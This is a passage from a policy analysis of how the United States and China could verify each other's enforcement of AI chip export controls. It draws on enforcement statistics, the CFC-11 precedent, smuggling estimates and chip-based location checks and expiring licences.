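According to BIS's annual report, indictments rose from 112 to 162 in 2025, and civil and criminal penalties together rose from about $16 million to about $324 million. One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties, for exporting chip-design software and hardware to blacklisted Chinese buyers. The other 52 civil cases of the fiscal year averaged about $250,000 each. Without Cadence, civil penalties would have risen from $10 million to about $13 million. The 45% rise in indictments is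 probably a better guide than the rise in penalties to how much harder the agency worked.

Fines also depend on the maximum the law allows. Peters told Congress that the maximum civil penalty was twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever was higher. A regulator that energetically pursues small smugglers will therefore collect less than one that settles a single case with a large exporter.

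BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025. Most of the first ten on the agency's own list have little to do with advanced technology, and none concerns AI chips. They include convictions for sending drones to Mexico to smuggle drugs, dealing in guns, filing false papers for stolen cars and sending aircraft parts to Venezuela. A foreign government that took the total as evidence of work against chip smuggling would be misled.

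Individual chip cases are more informative. The House committee lists six from February 2025 to March 2026, five of them American. In one, workers allegedly relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name and declared them as adapters. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another, in which the defendants allegedly tried to buy chips in California and ship them to China through Thailand. Prosecutors have to name suspects, describe evidence and face defence lawyers, so a series of such cases would be hard to fake.

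It is less clear what a big case implies about the rest of an agency's work. The $2.5 billion indictment shows that investigators could uncover a major scheme, but by then the purchases had run into a second year. In his testimony *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, treats the case as a sign of massive smuggling and a minimal response. He notes that BIS apparently added no one to the Entity List after the indictment. Warren wrote in July that there had been no additions since October 2025, compared with 465 in all of 2023. In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, Chung (2025) argues more broadly that American enforcement mainly punishes violations after they happen. If he is right, rising case numbers are poor evidence of how many violations officials prevent.

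While penalties were rising, a large gap opened in the rules. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that had absorbed older limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Feith thinks this accidentally let subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's best chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales require a licence. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, does not estimate how many chips were sold or how many companies bought them, but notes that buyers could keep using the chips. If officials did not treat these sales as violations, none of them would have appeared in the year's seizures or prosecutions.

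### What China publishes

A foreign reader of the American record can draw on the inspector general, congressional auditors, opposition senators and trade reporters, who all check BIS's claims and publish their disagreements. But most of these critics want tougher enforcement against China, so they would probably complain less loudly if BIS neglected a case that mattered mainly to Beijing.

China publishes less, and its figures are less relevant. Its customs administration announces total numbers of smuggling cases, and its national prosecution service publishes the number of people charged with broad classes of crime. Courts post judgments online, but far fewer since 2021. None of these data are broken down to show AI chips separately. Chinese law does not forbid a company to receive chips merely because American law restricts them. Much of what the US government calls chip smuggling is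 therefore an offence in China only if someone also evades duty or deceives customs.

| Indicator | What it can show | What outsiders see in the US | What outsiders see in China | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget and staff | How much priority the job gets | Money and positions for each unit | Budgets for whole agencies | Posts stay empty |
| Officers abroad and end-use checks | Whether anyone looks for the chips | Yearly totals and some audits | Very little | Smugglers stage sites, and easy checks count as much as hard ones |
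| Investigations | Whether officials follow up leads | Little before charges | Announcements of campaigns | Open files can lie idle |
| Seizures | That customs finds some contraband | Totals for all goods | Totals for all goods and selected cases | The count depends on the number of attempts |
| Cloud cut-offs | Whether providers refuse forbidden customers | Occasional company disclosures | Very little | Customers return under new names |
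| Charges and convictions | Willingness to take cases to court | Court files and press releases | Broad totals and selected judgments | Totals include unrelated crimes |
| Penalties | What violators have to pay | Amounts in each case | Selected cases | One case can dominate a year |

A state can also measure how its partner treats inspectors without relying on the partner's statistics. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, testified that in 2023 BIS put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List because they had failed to schedule end-use checks in time. The list warns exporters about foreign companies that BIS could not check. The House committee quotes a letter in which members of Congress say that visits in China need advance permission, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort. Under a joint agreement, each side could record how long the other took to arrange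 a visit. The existing delays are weak evidence of how China would behave under such an agreement, since it has never agreed to help enforce controls that the United States directs against it.

### Comparing an agency with itself

Chinese authorities ran two campaigns in 2025 that suggest a more useful comparison than national totals. In May the Commerce Ministry, police, state security, customs and the postal regulator began a joint operation against the smuggling of strategic minerals, whose export China restricts. In October the Financial Times reported that customs officers had begun strict checks for Nvidia chips at major ports. The checks were at first meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and later widened to cover smuggled chips.

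A co-enforcer could use campaigns like these as a baseline, comparing what an agency does about forbidden AI chips with what it does about crimes its government cares about. Suppose customs officers at one port follow up 80 of every 100 tips about smuggled minerals but only 15 of every 100 tips about AI chips. The government could not easily blame a shortage of staff, because the same officers handle both. For the United States, the baseline might be its export controls on Russia. GAO found that about 60% of the growth in BIS's funding over 12 years came in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and that the agency used much of it to respond to the invasion of Ukraine.

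Tips about chips may be harder to act on than tips about minerals, because minerals travel in bulk while a few boxes of chips can be worth millions of dollars. The port checks on Nvidia chips are good evidence that Chinese customs can search for AI chips when the leadership wants it to. But the checks suited China's policy of promoting its own chipmakers, so they are poor evidence that the leadership would want such searches at Washington's request.

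### Grading by peers

Governments already grade each other's policing of private criminals who launder money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 and which includes the United States and China, sets 40 recommendations on money laundering and related crimes. Experts from other governments review each member in turn. They read its laws and statistics, then spend about two weeks in the country questioning officials and companies.

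For each recommendation, the reviewers judge whether the country has the necessary laws and powers. They separately grade its effectiveness on 11 practical outcomes, from low to high, including whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering. The country has to demonstrate that its system works. A similar rule for AI would help a state check its partner's enforcement, since the partner could not earn a good mark just by arguing that nobody had proved it was failing.

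Separate marks are useful because a government can pass a law much faster than it can change how its police behave. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had serious difficulty taking effective action. Its reviewers gave the United States (in 2016) and China (in 2019) the lowest grade for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies. Chip smugglers rely on the same weakness. In one case on the House committee's list, the defendants allegedly exported chips through a Florida company that was supposedly in real estate.

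There is little evidence that the effectiveness grades track real performance. In *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018), Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday point out that nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder. Researchers therefore cannot test whether countries with high grades have less laundering. They also found that reviewers had made little serious use of data. The grades are expert opinion, though they may still capture something that experienced investigators recognize when questioning their foreign counterparts.

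FATF's reviewers also come from several countries, and the whole membership discusses their report, which is an advantage two co-enforcers would lack. If the United States and China were each other's only reviewers, either could retaliate for a bad review with one of its own, or the two could start exchanging good ones.

### When the partner knows what counts

A government that knows which figures its partner reads has a reason to improve those figures in particular. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their agent divides his effort between several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. If more work on one task makes work on another harder, a reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, a teacher paid according to test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

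In one version of the model, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even though she can measure one of the tasks. This happens when the unmeasured task is essential and the agent would do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. For co-enforcers, this means a treaty target for seizures could be worse than no target.

Suppose an agency has 100 months of investigators' time each year. A seizure at an airport takes one month, and an investigation of a smuggling network takes ten and often fails. If the agency divides its time equally, it makes 50 seizures and investigates five networks. If its partner judges it only by seizures, it can double them to 100 by dropping the network investigations, but it would then no longer pursue the organisers of the largest shipments.

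Something like this may have happened at BIS. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026), Kessler presented more enforcement, rather than more rules or blacklistings, as the key measure for national security. Penalties rose while Entity List additions stopped, as the model predicts. But diplomacy could also explain why the additions stopped. Feith says the administration shelved a rule extending the list to subsidiaries after Beijing threatened retaliation, and officials may have avoided new listings for the same reason.

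A defender of official records could answer that the verifying state need not rely on one number. It could combine staff, inspections, seizures, network investigations and convictions, so that an agency that neglected one would score lower on that measure. It could also wait until the end of the year to choose which ports or case files to examine. Faking all five measures would require customs, police and prosecutors to keep consistent false records, and at some point enforcing the rules would take less effort.

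Unannounced indicators work best when the partner can examine a lot. The economist Edward Lazear, in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), compares the problem to placing police on roads. When there are plenty of police, hiding their positions makes drivers slow down everywhere. When there are very few, drivers may decide the risk is negligible and speed on every road, so it is better to announce where the police are and keep at least those roads safe. A partner that could examine only two ports a year might likewise do better to name them in advance.

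Mixed indicators also cannot cover a task that nobody records. A minister can privately tell prosecutors to leave one well-connected company alone while they pursue everyone else. The budget would not change, seizures and convictions might even rise, and a random sample of case files would not include a case that nobody opened.

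## Judging a partner by results

A state could judge its partner by how much forbidden computing goes on, rather than by how hard the partner tries to stop it. If there is very little, the partner's motives hardly matter. Budgets and case files don't show when a minister privately spares a well-connected company, but if that company obtains forbidden chips, somebody may find them.

### A banned gas in the air

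The best precedent is the case of CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to end production of such gases by 2010. They report their own production to a United Nations secretariat, and the total they reported for CFC-11 was close to zero from 2006 onward.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found a problem that these reports had missed. They measured the air at remote sites around the world and did some bookkeeping. CFC-11 breaks down slowly in the upper atmosphere, with an average lifetime of 57.5 years in their model, so they could work out how much disappears each year. If the total in the air falls by less than that, somebody must be adding more:

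emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the total

In the decade after 2002, the air held about 6,000 gigagrams of CFC-11 (one gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). About 105 gigagrams broke down each year, but the total fell by about 50 a year, so annual emissions must have been about 55. The published estimate is 54. Much of that was legitimate, since foam in old buildings leaks the gas for decades. After 2012, the decline slowed by about half. Emissions averaged 67 gigagrams a year in 2014–2016, which was 13 more than in the earlier decade, give or take 5.

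Montzka and colleagues then looked for innocent explanations. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by 50%, and in their simulations this happened only when emissions rose. Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate. In Hawaii, air samples rich in CFC-11 had started to contain more of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

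*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) narrowed down the location using stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where pollution arrives in distinct plumes. The researchers combined the measurements with weather data to simulate where each plume had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase, and nobody has identified where the rest came from.

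Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in China's foam industry in 2018, according to the agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry rejected the 2019 finding but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties.

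Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18 gigagrams, or 26%, in a year, to about their 2008–2012 level, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Western and colleagues, 2021) found that eastern China's emissions had also returned to their earlier level. The region accounted for about 60% of the global fall, give or take 30 percentage points. The fall came before the pandemic slowed the economy, and Montzka and colleagues think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused it.

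Measured emissions were a better guide to the crackdown's success than official records. Chinese inspectors had found little illegal production compared with the measured rise in emissions, so an outsider who judged the crackdown by its inspections would probably have expected it to fail. The measurements did not show whether local officials had tolerated the factories before 2018 or failed to notice them, but once emissions fell, protecting the ozone layer no longer depended on knowing which.

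Chips are much harder to monitor than CFC-11. The gas escapes, lasts for decades and mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii can sample every country's emissions without any government's permission, while a smuggled chip stays inside a building. Almost all new CFC-11 was also illegal, whereas most AI chips are legal. A forbidden H100 is physically identical to a legal one, so a verifier who finds it still has to learn who owns it and what it is being used for.

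Even for the gas, Montzka and colleagues could only estimate unreported production at between 25 and 100 gigagrams a year, because new foam traps much of the gas. The first paper about the increase also appeared more than five years after the increase began, whereas a forbidden training run might take a few months.

### Estimating how many chips get through

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

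Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the researcher chooses a plausible range for each unknown and a computer draws a value from every range and combines them. Thousands of repetitions give a spread of possible answers. In the route they consider most likely, small sellers buy chips through shell companies abroad. They assume 38 to 150 sellers, each moving 17 to 1,000 chips a month. At the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers would each move about 130 chips a month, or 117,000 a year in total. With the same 75 sellers, the annual total would be about 15,000 if each sold 17 chips a month and 900,000 if each sold 1,000. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how many chips each seller moves, which nobody has measured.

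Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for banned chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those offering servers reported an average of about 1,200 chips and those offering single cards about 400. If those averages held for all 57 server listings and 75 card listings, the sellers would have had about 98,000 chips. This fits the simulation fairly well, but some listings were probably fake, and one dealer may have run several online shops. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

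An estimate this broad can show that American controls fail to stop a lot of smuggling, but it measures a partner's progress poorly. If better policing cut smuggling from 140,000 chips to 70,000, both figures would lie well within the range for a single year. The estimate can also change for reasons unrelated to the amount of smuggling. In 2023 the same two researchers gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median is 11 times as high, largely because journalists had since uncovered much bigger deals. A government accused of letting smuggling grow could therefore argue that the estimate rose only because reporters had investigated more.

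### Trade records, electricity and prices

A state can also look for missing chips in customs data. A legal shipment should be recorded as an export in one country and as an import in another. If American records list 1,000 servers leaving for Malaysia and Malaysian records list 600 arriving, 400 are unaccounted for. The explanation may be innocent, since the servers may still be at sea, they may have passed through a third port, or the two customs services may classify them differently.

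Matching records prove little, because a smuggler can declare chips honestly on import and lie when re-exporting them. Grunewald and Fist retell a case from The Information in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a local shell company and rented space in a data centre, so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the chips there. Some weeks later, the chips went to China. The records of their shipment to Malaysia could still have matched perfectly. Smugglers also told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys, which would keep the chips out of both countries' chip statistics.

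Implausibly large sales are another warning sign, but they can mislead. Grunewald and Fist point out that Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, more than they think the region needed. According to Nvidia's annual report, this figure is based on billing addresses. Many customers are invoiced through Singapore, but less than 2% of revenue came from goods shipped there. A co-enforcer that relied on the 18% figure could wrongly infer smuggling.

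A verifier could detect re-exported chips by comparing the number a country imports with the number running there. Malaysia's planned disclosure of chip imports and power use would help. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. Suppose Malaysia imported 50,000 H100-equivalents in a year and its data centres' power draw rose by only 30 megawatts. That increase would power about 30,000 chips, leaving about 20,000 unaccounted for, although some might be waiting for installation. A front company could also hide missing chips by running other machines to use up electricity. The comparison would depend on the accuracy of Malaysia's figures, so the United States and China would have to assess how hard its government had worked to collect them.

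Black-market prices react to enforcement faster than official statistics do. When smuggling becomes riskier, smugglers should charge more and take longer to deliver. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks, which suggests enforcement was not much of an obstacle. But prices also depend on demand. If Washington licensed more H200s for sale to China, fewer buyers would need smugglers and the black-market price would probably fall, just as it would if customs officers stopped searching. A co-enforcer would have to adjust for licensing, new Chinese chips and the growth of AI companies before it could attribute a change in price to its partner's enforcement.

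### Searching for undeclared data centres

A verifier could look for the computers themselves instead of tracking the trade. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research organisation Epoch AI to show how much public sources reveal. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15% of the total, or about 3 million. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so an intelligence agency could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner and leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips each.

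Satellites work well for finding data centres of about 10 megawatts (10,000 H100-equivalents) or more. A 10-megawatt data centre needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt data centre has cooling equipment like that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis, in which a computer program examined satellite images and found every data centre above the threshold but missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a more thorough search might find smaller sites.

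Operators could hide data centres from the search even above the 10-megawatt line. An operator that generates its own electricity stays out of the utility company's records. If it uses the grid, a foreign verifier needs the local utility's cooperation to notice it, so a partner that wanted to protect an illegal data centre could withhold the evidence that would expose it. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to more robust methods.

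Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, clusters of different sizes would reach three of the proposed ceilings in these times:

| Ceiling | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
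| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |

A cluster small enough to escape satellite detection would need most of a decade to exceed a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but a cluster a tenth of that size could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If algorithms keep becoming three times more efficient each year, a training run that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and the limit would have to fall with it. Judging a partner by results might therefore work when an agreement begins but become useless within a decade.

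Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that if the authorities tracked every new chip from the factory into a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. But this would work only if governments prevented chip smuggling. A state that stopped searching for hidden data centres would therefore have to trust its partner's customs service to stop the smuggling that supplies them.

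### Two governments, one result

Even a perfect count of forbidden chips would not by itself show how well each co-enforcer was doing its job, because both police the same trade and the count reflects their combined work. This problem did not arise with CFC-11, since under the Montreal Protocol each government is responsible for the factories on its own territory.

Suppose every smuggled shipment has to get past American officials and then Chinese ones. The share that gets through is the same in each of these cases:

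| Americans stop | Chinese stop, of what is left | Shipments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 0% | 75% | 25% |

An outsider who knows only that a quarter of the shipments got through cannot tell whether both governments enforced the rules or one did nothing. Separate seizure figures for each country would help show which, but each government would again be relying on the other's official records.

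*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) examines the incentives of people who produce something together when nobody can tell who contributed what, so they can divide only the joint result. Each member supplies all of his own effort but receives only part of what it produces. Suppose stopping a shipment is worth $5 million to each of the two governments and costs whichever one does the work $7 million. Together they would gain $3 million, but the one that acted would lose $2 million, so neither has a reason to act alone.

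Holmström proved that if the members of a team always share out everything they earn, no way of dividing it will lead them all to make the right effort. Each member would have to receive the full value of whatever he adds, so a team of two would need to pay out two dollars for every extra dollar it earned. His solution is a group penalty. Everyone does well if the team reaches its target and loses heavily if it falls short, so a member who slacks loses as much as anyone else. However, once a team has missed its target, the members would rather share what they have than give it up, so Holmström relies on an outsider, such as the owner of a firm, to withhold it. Washington and Beijing have no such outsider, and a threat to suspend the whole agreement whenever smuggling exceeded a limit would be hard to believe if each valued the other's restraint.

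The governments could divide responsibility for each leak by route or jurisdiction. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips change location or owner abroad within three months. With such a register, investigators who found an illegal cluster could trace its chips by serial number to the last honest report and ask which government was responsible for what happened next.

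This would work reasonably well when the whole violation takes place in one country. If a cloud company in Shanghai rents its own chips to a forbidden customer in the same city, the Chinese government should be held responsible, whoever made the chips. The Malaysian case is harder. A rule based on the original sale would make the United States responsible for failing to check the buyer, while a rule based on the port of entry would make China responsible. A rule based on where the chips disappeared would make Malaysia responsible, though it might not have joined the agreement. The co-enforcers could agree on any of these rules in advance, but each government would favour the one that attributed fewer leaks to it.

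Such a division would also cover only the leaks that somebody finds. China publishes less about enforcement than the United States, so a simple count of known leaks could make the United States look worse. A government might also improve its score without reducing smuggling overall, by guarding its own ports so well that smugglers moved to its partner's.

Still, a fair rule would be an improvement because it would replace one shared result with two separate ones. Each government would bear more of the consequences of its own neglect, although luck would affect both results.

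### Breaches too rare to count

Results are most useful when there are many of them. Montzka and colleagues had decades of measurements before emissions began to rise, and a co-enforcer might eventually have a similarly long record of small smuggling cases. But the breach that matters most, a third party training a system that nobody can control, may happen only once.

Suppose such a breach has a 1% chance of happening each year if the partner is diligent and a 5% chance if it shirks. A government that begins 80% confident that its partner is diligent would be 86% confident after ten years without a breach, because even a shirking partner would have a 60% chance of getting through the decade without one. A breach in the first year would cut the government's confidence from 80% to 44%, but by then the harm might be irreversible.

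The co-enforcers could treat small leaks as warnings of large ones, as airlines do with near misses, if both have the same causes, such as careless customs officers. But large leaks can also have different causes. In the second smuggling route that Grunewald and Fist describe, real cloud companies order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year directly from manufacturers and secretly pass many of them on. They give only a 20% chance that smugglers used this route on a large scale in 2024. If a government drove every small dealer off the internet but left one such company alone, the number of leaks could fall even as a forbidden cluster grew.

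## Whether chips that report on themselves reduce the need for trust

Smuggled chips are harder to find than CFC-11 because they emit nothing that a distant station could measure. Engineers could change that with *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, functions built into a chip or its firmware (the basic software that controls it) that report on or limit how the chip is used. For example, a computer can check whether a particular chip is within 750 km of Singapore. The more a state can verify this way, the less it has to judge efforts that nobody can measure, such as how carefully its partner's customs officers search cargo.

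### Measuring a chip's distance

Location verification uses two things that advanced AI chips already have, a secret key unique to each chip and the ability to sign messages with it. As Avellar describes the method, it relies on *landmark servers*, which are trusted computers at known places. A test has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a message, which should be a fresh random number so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
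2. The chip signs the message with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server works out the greatest distance from which a reply could have arrived in that time.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

greatest distance = 300 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply in 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 17 milliseconds to reply to a Singapore server, and in practice at least 26, because light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space.

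A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make a signal outrun light. A fast reply therefore proves that the key is nearby. A slow one might come from Shenzhen or from a data centre next door with a bad connection, and a chip that doesn't reply at all may be broken, unplugged or still in its crate. Satellite navigation would be a poor substitute because it is easy to fake and its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

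Avellar warns that smugglers could also shorten reply times with private fibre links. This would help them only if the verifier sets a loose time limit. If the verifier accepts any reply under 30 milliseconds because the local network is slow, a chip in Shenzhen with a good enough link could pass as one in Singapore, but it would fail a 17-millisecond limit however good the link was.

Two tests show how much location checks depend on the network. *5G CATS* (2026) simulates chips that answer over a mobile network. With ordinary 5G settings, honest replies took between about 27 and 57 milliseconds. A verifier that accepted all of them would give a smuggler up to 30 milliseconds to spare. At about 100 km of fibre per millisecond, he could hide chips up to 3,000 km away. A faster type of 5G service cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, and the test then rejected every reply relayed over 300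 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used public measurement servers to check where rented AI chips were. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out 9 of 11 false ones. One of the 169 measuring stations that responded gave a physically impossible result because its operator had registered the wrong location, so a verifier also needs to be sure where its own servers are.

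Location checks must be more precise near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under a millisecond to prove that it was still in Vietnam. Avellar recommends dense networks of servers near places where diversion is likely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* estimates 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is 2% to 10% of the 2026 budget of BIS's enforcement unit.

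### Licences that run out

A location test only produces information, but a chip could also be designed to need permission to keep working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a design in which a regulator sends each chip a licence, a signed message that allows a certain amount of computing. When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a valid, unused licence and verifies the regulator's signature. It then tracks how much computing it does and halts when it has used up the allowance, unless it has another licence.

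The amount of work each licence allows determines how much a smuggler can do before his chips stop. If each licence allowed a month's work, 10,000 diverted H100s with fresh licences could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep them below 10²⁴ FLOP, each licence would have to run out within three days.

Short licences are risky for honest users. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends making licences last long enough for engineers to restore a broken connection, perhaps days, and planning to deliver new ones by satellite or by carrying a storage device to the site. The firmware design would ideally let a chip store several licences to avoid interruptions, but a smuggler could then use all of them.

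*5G CATS* combines licences with location tests. A chip that passes a test gets a short lease to compute, and one that misses a test is suspended until it next passes. A harsher design that erased a chip's key after one failure would have permanently disabled compliant chips whose replies were late.

### Signed records of use

Chips could also record their own activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a security module in the chip creates a pair of matching keys. The verifier receives the public key, and the private key stays inside the chip. A protected part of the chip then measures the chip's activity, for example by counting clock cycles, and the module signs the result with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the figures came from that chip and that nobody has altered them since.

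Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If signed records account for 650,000, then 70,000 are missing. At 40% of top speed, the chips could have performed 10²³ operations in that time, a tenth of what a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs. The verifier could therefore rule out a forbidden run of that size without learning what the data centre's customers were doing, if no other site contributed.

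That condition is hard to check. An operator can leave some chips off the list, and one customer can divide a job among several data centres. An operator could also mix irrelevant calculations into a training run to disguise it as other work. A verifier would therefore need to know which chips exist and how they are connected before relying on their records.

### What a co-enforcer gains

Location tests would let a co-enforcer detect some diversion without its partner's help. Under daily tests, the roughly 2,400 H100s that went to China through a rented Malaysian data centre would have stopped replying as soon as somebody unplugged them. One chip that stops replying is weak evidence of diversion, but 2,400 would be hard to explain as ordinary faults. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the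 Malaysian site would have lost about 11 chips a year.

A check of the chips' keys should also have exposed the alleged fake servers in the $2.5 billion smuggling case. Someone with a hair dryer can move labels and serial numbers, but a non-working replica cannot sign a message. Avellar suggests checking serial numbers first, then using a powered-on chip's key to verify its identity.

Expiring licences would let a co-enforcer disable chips without its partner's help, if it controlled the renewals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this kind of licensing a "pause button", because an authority could stop large training runs even after the chips were in use. A smuggler's cluster would stop when its last licence ran out, even if the local authorities were protecting him.

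The same systems could also prove that a partner was told of a possible violation and did nothing. If a signed, timestamped report of each failed test went to both governments at once, neither could later claim that it hadn't known. Automatic alerts would rule out the excuse that a tip came too late. They would also weaken the excuse that forged papers misled the partner, since the chip's replies don't depend on its paperwork. The partner could still claim that it had nobody available to investigate.

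Licences could create a record of some failures to enforce the rules. If a government had to sign each licence renewal and kept signing for chips that had failed their location tests, its signatures would be evidence against it. It might blame a careless clerk or faulty software, but that would be difficult if it had renewed the licences for the same 2,000 chips ten times.

### Chips outside the system

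Self-reporting works only if chips have the necessary functions and their owners have not disabled them. Many existing chips could run location software after an update, but someone who has smuggled a chip has no reason to install the update. Baker and colleagues think insecure chips may need to be replaced. Waiting for untraced chips to become obsolete would not solve the problem, because improvements in training efficiency let them do more.

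For older chips whose owners are known, Avellar proposes a check that needs no new functions. BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a central register and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner had secretly sold a tenth of a large shipment, a request for 20 randomly chosen chips would include at least one missing chip 88% of the time. Two co-enforcers could each make such requests through their own embassies, though they would need the host country's permission and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

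Chips from Chinese makers are a larger gap. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes new controls, puts Huawei's shipments of AI accelerators in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. These chips are generally weaker than Nvidia's best, but American export law would not require a location function in any of them. If a co-enforcement agreement covered only American designs, a third party could buy Chinese ones. Beijing would have to impose the same requirements on Huawei, and Washington would then have to judge how strictly Beijing enforced them.

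Tampering is a threat even to new chips. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the main weakness. If somebody extracts it, another machine in Singapore can answer quickly enough to pass the timing check while the real chip works in Shenzhen. Extracting the key would be much harder for an ordinary smuggler than forging a customs form, but a government laboratory might manage it. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to be able to get around the chip-based methods until security research makes substantial progress.

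Self-reporting chips might therefore be more useful for policing third parties than for verifying a rival government's restraint, since most smugglers have fewer resources than a state. But a partner that wanted to shirk could lend a favoured company its experts or the keys it had extracted from chips. Such active help would involve more people than leaving enforcement posts vacant, so whistleblowers and intelligence services would have a better chance of exposing it.

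### Who holds the keys

A regulator that can refuse to renew chip licences could also disable chips that another country's economy depends on. Someone who stole the regulator's signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

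For two rival governments, such a rule could bring back the need for trust that the hardware was meant to reduce. If both have to approve a shutdown, a partner that wants to protect a smuggler can veto it. If both have to approve each renewal, either can cut off the smuggler, but also the other's lawful data centres during a quarrel over Taiwan. If one signature is enough to renew, a shirking partner can keep the smuggler's chips running, though this at least leaves a record of who renewed the licences. The governments could protect their domestic data centres by requiring licences only for chips in third countries, but a smuggler could then look for a buyer inside China or the United States.

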